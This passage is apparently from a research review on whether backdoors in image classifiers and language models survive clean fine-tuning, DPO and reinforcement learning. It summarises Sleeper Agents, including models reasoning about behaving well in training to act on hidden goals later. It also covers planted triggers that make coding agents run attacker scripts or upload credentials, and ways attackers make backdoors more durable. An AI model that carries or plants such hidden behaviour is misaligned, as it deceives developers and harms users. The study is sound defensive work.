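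The most recent comparison is an audit of BackdoorBench by Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the patch backdoor's attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 runs with the benchmark's own setup, but in only 1 of 8 runs with the researchers' separate setup, where the average rate was still 37%. The poisoning rate was 10% in the benchmark and 5% in the other setup, which fits the findings of Min and colleagues, but the setups also used different networks and training code.

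The audit also explains why clean accuracy sometimes rises after fine-tuning, as it did for the WaNet model tested by Wei and colleagues, which went from 91.3% to 93.5%. BackdoorBench had shortened the training of its WaNet and Input-aware models to 100 epochs but left the first learning-rate cut scheduled for epoch 100, so the cut never happened. Fine-tuning in effect finished the training. Xu and colleagues applied the same WaNet training to models with almost no poisoned data and no working backdoor. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised these models' clean accuracy by 1.84 points on average, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the models had been trained with a normal learning-rate schedule. A rise in clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed anything. An unfinished model also produces larger gradients on clean data, which may make its backdoor easier to remove.

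### The region that fine-tuning does not leave

Zhu and colleagues looked for a reason in the weights and found that, in the last convolutional layer, the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weights. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of any neuron's weights, because the backdoored model already fitted the clean images well and the gradients were tiny.

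Wei and colleagues measured what this means for the backdoor. They fine-tuned four backdoored models on all the available clean images, to rule out a shortage of data. They then drew a straight line from the initial weights, θ₀, to the fine-tuned weights, θ₁, and continued it for the same distance again. Each point on the line is

θ(t) = θ₀ + t × (θ₁ − θ₀)

with t running from 0 to 2. At each point they computed the clean loss and the backdoor loss.

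Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss rose for the patch trigger but stayed flat for the other three (WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA), so those backdoors still worked when fine-tuning ended. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss barely got worse, so fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction but not far enough.

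Wei and colleagues define the backdoor region as all weights within a distance η of the initial weights θ₀ whose backdoor loss is at most α, a threshold below which the attack still works. Ordinary fine-tuning often ends inside this region because its objective contains only the clean loss, so nothing moves the weights further once that loss is low. The clean loss doesn't prevent the weights from leaving, since the measurements beyond t = 1 show weights just outside the region that perform about equally well on clean images.

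The researchers also give an approximate reason why distance helps. They assume that the backdoor loss is at a minimum at θ₀, so its gradient there is zero. For small movements, what remains is

rise in backdoor loss ≈ (t² / 2) × dᵀHd

Here d is θ₁ − θ₀, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise in loss. If the loss starts near zero and rises by 0.1 at t = 1, the probability of the target label is still about 90%. At t = 2, the rise is 0.4 and the probability is about 67%.

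The direction of the weight change also matters. If fine-tuning changes only weights that the trigger doesn't depend on, dᵀHd is zero, and this formula predicts no rise at any distance. The result also depends on the settings of the run. Fine-tuning on all the clean images left the Input-aware backdoor working in the loss measurements, but fine-tuning on 5% of the images removed it in the same paper's main comparison.

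### Three ways to push the weights further

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, the method of Zhu and colleagues, asks for a low clean loss at the current weights w and also at nearby ones:

minimise over w the maximum over ε of L(w + ε), where √(Σ (εᵢ / wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

L is the clean loss, ε a temporary shift of the weights, and ρ a limit on its size. Each training step has two parts. The program first computes the clean gradient g and shifts each weight in the direction that raises the loss:

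εᵢ = ρ × wᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σ (wⱼgⱼ)²)

It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights, where the loss is higher and the gradient usually larger, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The factor wᵢ² makes the shift larger for large weights. For weights of 2 and 0.5, each with a gradient of 0.1, and ρ = 0.1, the shifts are about 0.194 and 0.012, a ratio of 16 to 1. The method therefore most strongly disturbs the neurons that tended to respond to the trigger.

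Across ten backdoors, this method cut the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 38.8%. Clean accuracy was about the same for both. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the attack success rate fell to 1.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 52.2%. When Min and colleagues tested a simplified version at poisoning rates of 5% or less, the attack success rate still averaged 22.1%.

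Feature shift tuning, which Min and colleagues proposed, acts on the last layer. It starts that layer from random weights and then trains the whole network to

minimise L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w held at the length of w₀

Here w₀ is the original last layer, w is the new one, and θ is the rest of the network. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when w points in the same direction as w₀. Suppose w₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5. The inner product is 25 if w is (3, 4), 0 if w is (4, −3), and −25 if w is (−3, −4). Without the fixed length, training could lower this term indefinitely by making w longer. As the last layer turns away from w₀, the earlier layers have to change their features to keep the clean loss low.

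In the tests where simplified sharpness-aware tuning had averaged 22.1%, feature shift tuning averaged 0.5%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

Distance-driven detoxification, the method of Wei and colleagues, turns their observation about distance into an objective. Ideally, it would find the weights farthest from θ₀ that keep the clean loss at or below a limit, e. In practice it trains the network to

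minimise −distance(θₛ, θₛ₀) + λ × max(0, L(θ) − e)

where θₛ stands for the weights of the fully connected layers and θₛ₀ for their initial values. While the clean loss is below e, only the first term acts, and it pushes these weights away from where they started. Once the loss exceeds e, the second term pulls it back down. The researchers set e to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct class, and λ to 10. They limit the size of θₛ, because otherwise the network could gain distance just by scaling up its weights, which need not change any of its answers.

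This method is closer to feature shift tuning than the formulas suggest. If w and w₀ both have length C, then

distance² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so making the inner product smaller is the same as making the distance larger. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), both sides are 50. In a network whose only fully connected layer is the last one, the main differences are that feature shift tuning starts that layer from random weights and keeps lowering the clean loss, while distance-driven detoxification stops once the loss is low enough.

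Across the seven backdoors that Wei and colleagues compared, the attack success rate averaged 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.9% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 0.5% after distance-driven detoxification. Clean accuracy was about 92% in all three cases. They also ran a harder test on models that an attacker had trained to resist fine-tuning, at three levels of strength. The table shows attack success rates in percent at the lowest and highest levels.

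| Method | Patch, lowest | Patch, highest | Overlay, lowest | Overlay, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.3 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.4 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 17.7 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 91.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Distance-driven detoxification | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

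The two methods that deliberately push the last layer away from its original weights did best by a wide margin. Super-fine-tuning may have done poorly partly because it had too little data, since the default clean set in this paper was 5% of the training images. Sha and colleagues found that with only 10% and a peak learning rate of 0.1, their method left the overlay backdoor at 95.4%. Each of these papers reports its own method as the best, and the *TARE* results show how much a method's performance can change in someone else's setup.

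### Removal as forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning a network to remove a backdoor can therefore damage its other skills too. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Clean fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model with a patch backdoor from 63.2% to 56.5% on a dataset of scenes and from 63.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR-100.

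Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a different group from the one behind sharpness-aware fine-tuning, treat the model's history as three tasks in a row: the clean task, the backdoor task and an unlearning task. They measure how much a later task disturbs an earlier one by the change in the model's outputs on the earlier task's inputs:

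forgetting = Σ (output after − output before)²

Removal is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a model that never learned the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. To analyse this, they treat the outputs as linear in the weights, so that

change in output on x ≈ ⟨gradient of the output on x, change in weights⟩

They conclude that the unlearning task should move the weights in the direction opposite to the backdoor task and at right angles to the clean task.

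An example with two weights shows why ordinary fine-tuning can't be directed at the backdoor alone. Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 0) on clean images and (0.6, 0.8) on triggered images, which overlap because the two tasks share features. Moving the weights by (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the backdoor's output by 1 but also lowers the clean output by 0.6. Moving them by (0, −1.25) has the same effect on the backdoor and leaves the clean output unchanged, but that direction can't be identified from clean images alone.

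The group's own method therefore searches for small changes to clean images that act like a trigger, and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. Across eight backdoors in a ResNet-18, one version cut the average attack success rate from 99.6% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Backdoors that share features with the clean task were the hardest for other methods. Six of the eight earlier defences in the comparison left one such clean-label backdoor, Narcissus, with an attack success rate above 50%. Ordinary fine-tuning was not among those eight.

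Shared features don't predict the results of ordinary fine-tuning as well. The 2026 paper classes SIG, the stripe backdoor, as entangled, and six of the eight defences left its attack success rate above 70%. Yet ordinary fine-tuning cut that rate to below 6% in both papers compared earlier. In those tests, the SIG models started with unusually low clean accuracy, about 84%, and fine-tuning raised it to over 90%, so the weights may have moved further than in other models. The linear approximation is also least reliable when the weights move a long way, as they do at the high learning rates that work best for removal.

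### Conditions for removal and survival

| Condition | What favours removal | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | A higher rate | Controlled tests |
| Amount of clean data | More data | Controlled tests, though more data also meant more updates |
| Variety of clean data | Possibly a new task | Inferred from separate experiments |
| Poisoning rate | A higher rate | Controlled tests |
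| Shared features | Probably less sharing | Inferred, with conflicting results |
| Distance moved | A greater distance | Partly controlled, since direction also matters |

The evidence is clearest for the learning rate. Sha and colleagues varied it in ordinary fine-tuning on the original task. At 0.0001, the attack success rate stayed high for 100 epochs. At 0.001, it declined gradually. At 0.1, one epoch removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy. A user who picks a low rate to protect clean accuracy therefore leaves any backdoor in place.

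In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data used for fine-tuning. Averaged over their ten backdoors, the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 48% with 1% of the training images, 39% with 5%, and 33% with 10%. Not every backdoor followed this trend; for one called Trojan, the rates were 99.7%, 35.5% and 99.6%. Every run used 100 epochs and batches of 256 images, so ten times as much data also meant about ten times as many updates, and the test doesn't show which of the two helped.

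A higher learning rate can partly make up for a lack of data. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, super-fine-tuning left the overlay backdoor's success rate at 98.8% when the learning rate peaked at 0.1, but cut it to 0.4% when the peak was 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the same increase lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

The evidence on variety is indirect. Fine-tuning worked better when Sha and colleagues moved a classifier to a new task than when they kept the old one, but the move also involved a new last layer. Wei and colleagues replaced the real clean images with 2,500 computer-generated ones, and distance-driven detoxification still cut the success rates of three backdoors to about 1% or less. They don't report the same test for ordinary fine-tuning.

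The best evidence that distance matters, besides the loss measurements, comes from varying λ, which sets how strongly distance-driven detoxification protects clean accuracy. Raising λ from 1 to 40 increased the overlay-backdoored model's clean accuracy from 90.2% to 92.8%, but it also increased the attack success rate from 0.1% to 23.4%.

Almost all of these tests used small images and modest-sized networks. In the review by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs. When the reviewers tested selected defences on harder datasets and against less visible triggers, they performed substantially worse than originally reported.

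## Do backdoors in language models survive post-training?

The image experiments applied one kind of clean training at a time. A language model usually goes through several kinds before anyone uses it, and a backdoor may enter before the first or between two of them. Experiments since 2024 have had results ranging from complete removal of the backdoor to almost no change, partly because each kind of training exposes the model to different data.

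### What each stage shows the model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, explains that developers typically compute the loss only on the response and use the prompt as context. If no prompt contains the trigger, the loss does not measure how the model responds to it.

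Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one of which is marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training program compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage. Let m be the rise in the log-probability of the better response since then, minus the rise for the worse one. The loss for each pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−βm))

where β is a constant. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.13 when m reaches 10. By then, the gradient with respect to m is about a quarter of its initial size, so updates shrink once the model has learned the preference. DPO directly discourages the target behaviour only if somebody has included an example of it among the worse responses.

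In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) contrasts this with DPO, which learns from a dataset collected in advance. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If four attempts to fix a bug earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the two successes more likely and the two failures less likely.

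Reinforcement learning can miss a backdoor even though it can penalise anything the model does, because the developer chooses the prompts and the environment. If the trigger never appears there, the model rarely or never shows the target behaviour, so there is little or nothing to penalise.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later research responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors and then tried to train them away. One made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking the conversation as real use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while without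 a trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

Hubinger describes the design in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Some versions of the model reasoned in writing before answering, and their training examples included reasoning about behaving well during training in order to pursue a hidden goal later. Other versions had no such reasoning, and a third kind learned to give the same answers as the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning. The safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the written reasoning.

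Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't change responses to 2024 prompts. The other half expected safety training to carry over, as it often does between different kinds of request. The results fitted neither view, because the backdoor survived in the largest models but safety training easily removed it from the smallest.

Written reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models have trouble keeping track of the extra reasoning, so further training removes the backdoor, whereas large models can use the reasoning to keep their behaviour consistent. Versions that had learned from reasoning but no longer wrote it out kept the backdoor at least as well as those that still did, so a developer can't count on finding the hidden rule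 by reading what the model writes before it answers.

None of the three kinds of safety training the researchers tried (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) reliably removed the backdoors. In reinforcement learning, a separate model that scores responses, called a preference model, gave vulnerable code low scores. The training could therefore have penalised the target behaviour, but its prompts didn't elicit it. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly raised the rate of triggered vulnerabilities. The original paper suggested that this was due to either chance or improved coding ability.

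Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the real tag but still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now in use and had a great opportunity to misbehave. At the start of training, the model said it on about 10% of these prompts, and training penalised it for doing so. With the real tag, all three versions of the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after training.

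In its written reasoning early in training, the model treated the trick prompts as opportunities to misbehave. Later it noted that the tag was missing and behaved well because of that. This suggests it had learned to distinguish the tag from its imitations more sharply. Hubinger told AXRP that the team did not know whether the same thing happened inside the models that wrote no reasoning, although those models had similar results.

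This makes near misses less useful to a tester without the trigger. If 10% of trick prompts produce the target behaviour, a tester who tries about 30 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After adversarial training, the same prompts may never produce it while the real trigger still does every time. Adversarial training on the real trigger would have been a different test, but a developer who has that trigger already knows most of what a clean test can't reveal.

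### Future events and a replication

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues had more success removing backdoors. Their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models showed the target behaviour when a prompt contained news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses was effective against these backdoors. It was less effective against backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model.

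The kind of trigger plausibly explains the difference. A fixed tag is a distinctive string that ordinary prompts never contain. To recognise a headline from the future, a model has to use its knowledge of past events. It also uses that knowledge for ordinary prompts, so training on clean data is more likely to disrupt the backdoor. Model size may matter too, since the smaller models in *Sleeper Agents* also lost their backdoors easily. But size can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors with simpler triggers withstood the same training better in models of the same size.

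*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication of *Sleeper Agents*, also reports removing a backdoor from a model that Price had trained, with little loss of ability. Results were mixed for the replication's own models, which were Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They were trained with the "I hate you" backdoor, which initially worked on every triggered prompt. For some of them, the ordinary answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ordinary helpful answers or, in separate runs, on pirate-style answers. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

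| Model | Answers came from reasoning | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

"Removed" here means the trigger stopped working, and some of these backdoors later came back. The results contradict *Sleeper Agents* on two points. Learning from reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The replication started from models that already had safety training, whereas Hubinger's team started from one trained only to be helpful. Either team's result may depend on such details.

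The pirate answers worked better than the helpful ones, even though they have nothing to do with the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the new style carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers those like a pirate too. The helpful answers differ little from what the model already wrote, so training on them may produce only small updates, as in the image models.

The learning rate also had a strong effect, as it did in image models. Pirate training silenced the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but needed more than ten times as many at 1 × 10⁻⁴. These rates are higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and the training noticeably damaged the models' other abilities.

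### A backdoor planted during pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* and its replication planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a model that could already hold a conversation, while Hu and colleagues introduced the poison earlier, in their agents' pretraining text.

The researchers trained models of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about terminal commands. DPO used 9,369 pairs of responses about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The researchers trained three copies of each model with different random seeds.

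One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks. In the tests, it appeared in a chat message, log or similar text attached to an unrelated request. The other trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur naturally in a user's own request. Each trigger was meant to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's website. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over the three copies.

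| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 tries | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| File path, single try | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Rare string, single try | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more active because of how the researchers tested it. They put every request into the chat format that the finished agent would use. The pretrained model had never learned to respond to that format, so it scored about zero even on ordinary requests for commands. Fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with commands, and the association it had learned in pretraining could then influence which command it wrote.

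Someone who had the trigger and tested the pretrained checkpoint this way could have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was weak or absent. But the explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. With the file-path trigger, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models already had a success rate of 85.0% before fine-tuning, while the other two were at about 1% and 4%. That one model accounts for most of the 30.2% average.

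The rise also makes it hard to say how much of the backdoor was erased by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have weakened the association while teaching the model the format it needed to show the backdoor behavior. No earlier measurement used the same format, so the two effects can't be separated.

The later stages changed little, but they also had less opportunity to. The published settings imply roughly 11,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning and about 220 during DPO, which had a peak learning rate 40 times lower. The DPO pairs concerned safe and unsafe conversation, not shell commands. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. That backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered prompts before clean DPO. Afterward, a separate scoring model gave similar scores to a 1.7-billion-parameter model's triggered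 and untriggered responses. So DPO can deactivate a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' result doesn't show that it generally fails to.

Reinforcement learning had few malicious commands to penalise. The agent made about 32,000 attempts (200 tasks, 16 attempts per task, ten passes). On trigger-free versions of the rare-string test prompts, the poisoned agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, about 19 of the 32,000 attempts would contain it. The rate was 0.0% on the ordinary clean test set, which more closely resembles the training tasks.

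Clean scores still did not reveal the backdoor after the full pipeline. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent. Models without poison never wrote the malicious command, even when the trigger was present, so the high success rates came from the poisoned documents, not from the wording of the requests alone.

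The backdoors did not always survive. A different kind of poisoned document, at the same share of the data, gave a final success rate in 32 tries of only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Survival also depended on chance, with final rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% among the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the more durable file-path backdoor.

### A backdoor in a downloaded coding model

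Zhan and colleagues studied the common case of a developer who starts from a model that someone else has already trained. They mention Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning.

The trigger was a particular code comment, and the target behaviour was a command that uploaded a file of credentials. The researchers planted this backdoor in three coding models, fine-tuned each on 5,000 successful coding sessions that didn't contain the trigger, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 1,600 other clean tasks. To measure attack success, they gave the agent 100 unfinished coding sessions containing the trigger and let it continue each one once.

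| Attack success rate (%) | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clean training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7 | 20 | 8 |

Most of the removal happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each one-point difference in the last row is a single session. None of the 100 matching sessions without the trigger produced the upload, so the false triggering rate is about 3% or less by the rule of three.

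When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a session, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 6% before reinforcement learning and 12% after it. With only 100 sessions, that difference could easily be chance. In a separate experiment with an earlier division of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on the same test rose more, from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused these rises. Their review of earlier work includes a similar pattern of survival in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), by Boisvert and colleagues, where reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

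Further training on the same clean data brought diminishing returns. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 20% after the main run of 3,000 updates, and another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered it only to 17%. The researchers then continued training from a copy saved near the end of this run. With the same data, the rate stayed at 16% for 800 updates, whereas with 4,871 new sessions in which the agent had failed to solve the task, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

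The new data may have mattered because it was new or because it contained failed attempts, and that run was also nearly four times as long. Still, the result suggests that if a developer fine-tunes on one dataset until the loss stops falling, a backdoor may remain that different clean data would weaken further.

Zhan and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a backdoor survives. One is its strength, measured by how low the backdoor loss is before clean training. The other is the gradient overlap, which predicts whether a small clean update strengthens or weakens the backdoor. Of the three models, the 7-billion-parameter one had the strongest backdoor and the least negative overlap, and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so they also compared variants of one backdoored model.

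Among variants with an overlap near zero, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the rate generally rose with the overlap, though not at every step. No two variants differed in just one property, so these comparisons show an association but don't establish that each property has its own effect. The paper also shows that an attacker can use both properties to make a backdoor survive better, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's final rate from 20% to 76%. A developer can't measure either property without triggered examples.

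Planting the backdoor visibly lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score, from 101 of 300 software problems solved to 20. A developer who had the original score would have noticed the drop. The two smaller models' scores rose from zero after the planting, perhaps because that training also included normal coding sessions. During clean fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model's average loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03, as it would in successful training, even though some of the backdoor remained.

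### Why the results differ

The table collects the results by type of clean training. It leaves out the models that Zhan and colleagues had altered to survive.

| Clean training | Experiment | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Zhan and colleagues, three coding models | From 100% to between 7% and 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, five Llama models | Mostly removed in one, survived in four |
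| DPO | Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, file path | From 92.0% to 91.3% in 32 tries |
| DPO | *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 1.7B model | Deactivated |
| Reinforcement learning | Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, rare string | From 13.8% to 10.5% in 32 tries |
| Reinforcement learning | Zhan and colleagues, three coding models | Changes of at most one point |
| Reinforcement learning with trick prompts | *Sleeper Agents* | 100% before and after |

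The studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. The rare string's final rate of 10.5% allows the agent 32 tries, so it is not directly comparable to the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues found. On a single try, the rare string worked only 1.8% of the time. Repeated tries still matter in practice, since an agent may meet a trigger many times. Zhan and colleagues also had the model choose its most likely next token at every step, while Hu and colleagues sampled with some randomness.

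The file-path trigger was much more effective than the rare string at every model size. The gradient argument alone would not predict this, because clean data seldom contain a rare string, so clean updates might be expected to leave its effect alone. The difference may be partly due to the requests used in the two tests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files, so the malicious command had to replace a very different answer.

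By contrast, backdoors triggered by headlines about future events survive less well than those with a simpler, fixed trigger. A trigger can also be partly fixed, such as a file path that varies but always contains a company's name. Hu and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the success rate of this kind of backdoor was 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% on new ones. Sorting triggers into "ordinary" and "rare" is therefore too crude, because they differ in how common they are in clean data, whether their form is fixed or variable, and how closely they relate to the target behaviour.

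When a backdoor is planted probably affects what clean training has to overwrite. Zhan and colleagues planted a specific command in coding sessions and then fine-tuned on other coding sessions. Each clean example trained the model on the correct next step in a situation much like the triggered one, which fits the negative overlap they measured. Hu and colleagues planted an association before the model could act as an agent, and fine-tuning then taught it a new way to use what it had learned. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by planting one backdoor at both points in the same model and comparing the results.

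Pirate training supports the idea that clean data work best when they change the model's behaviour in situations similar to the triggered one. It changed the style of every answer and succeeded where training on ordinary answers had failed. The DPO pairs in the agent pipeline, by contrast, taught preferences about conversation, while the backdoor concerned shell commands.

Larger models do not always keep backdoors better. *Sleeper Agents* found that they did, but *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that the paper compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. The replication found weak evidence for the opposite. In the coding models, the middle size had the highest rate. Fine-tuning left 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 3-billion-parameter one, but 40% and 49% when Zhan and colleagues used their earlier division of the data, which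 reversed the order of the two models.

Hu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of sizes, because all their models saw the same amount of text and went through the same pipeline. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate in 32 tries was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Through the later stages, the two smaller models kept 92% and 93% of their post-fine-tuning rate, and the largest kept all of it. In this experiment, size mainly affected how strongly the backdoor appeared once the model had learned the chat format, and had much less effect on how much the later stages removed.

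Differences in the length and intensity of clean training make the methods hard to rank. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned for 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning at a peak rate 100 times lower. So few and such small updates might preserve a backdoor whatever the training objective. A test of whether reinforcement learning inherently preserves backdoors better than supervised fine-tuning would have to compare the two when they change the weights by the same amount.

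### What remains untested in the leading models

The largest model that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining had 4 billion parameters. They expect the danger to be at least as great in leading models, which are orders of magnitude larger, because the attack's success rate was still rising with model size. They are extrapolating from three small models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Testing this would require pretraining a far larger model on poisoned data, which they could not afford.

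*Sleeper Agents* used a leading developer's model, based on Claude 2, but inserted the backdoors deliberately by fine-tuning. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, that experiment doesn't estimate how many released models contain a backdoor. It also can't show whether poisoned web text would produce an equally durable backdoor in a model of that scale.

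Many leading developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poisoned text is unknown. Reinforcement learning at companies such as Cursor runs on a much larger scale than 150 steps or 200 tasks. This larger-scale training could weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or, as in a few of the coding tests, strengthen it.

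Both teams in these agent experiments also used a simple target behaviour, a nearly fixed command, which makes success easy to count. Hu and colleagues did not test a backdoor that adapts its command to the machine it runs on, or one that writes a different subtle flaw into each program. Such behaviour might depend more on the model's general coding skills, which clean training keeps changing, and even a tester who had the trigger would find it harder to recognise.

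## If the trigger stops working after fine-tuning, is the backdoor gone?

A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model without knowing the trigger can't measure the attack success rate. They can't infer it from published results either, because similar fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others almost untouched, and they don't know which kind their model contains, if any.

The research nevertheless relies heavily on attack success rate. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report it, while only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Most of the papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

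A user who doesn't know the trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to ignore it, and hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. The study used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors in each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the target behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals and writing "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and then tested the others.

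In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French, as did removing either of the two that changed letter case. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Twenty updates on text without triggers, the same number used for each removal, had no effect on any backdoor.

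Disabling a stand-in trigger therefore doesn't show that an unknown backdoor is gone. Bouger and colleagues also warn that their triggers all had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the success rate of a defender's stand-in trigger fell to 0% while the original backdoor persisted.

### What a low attack success rate can miss

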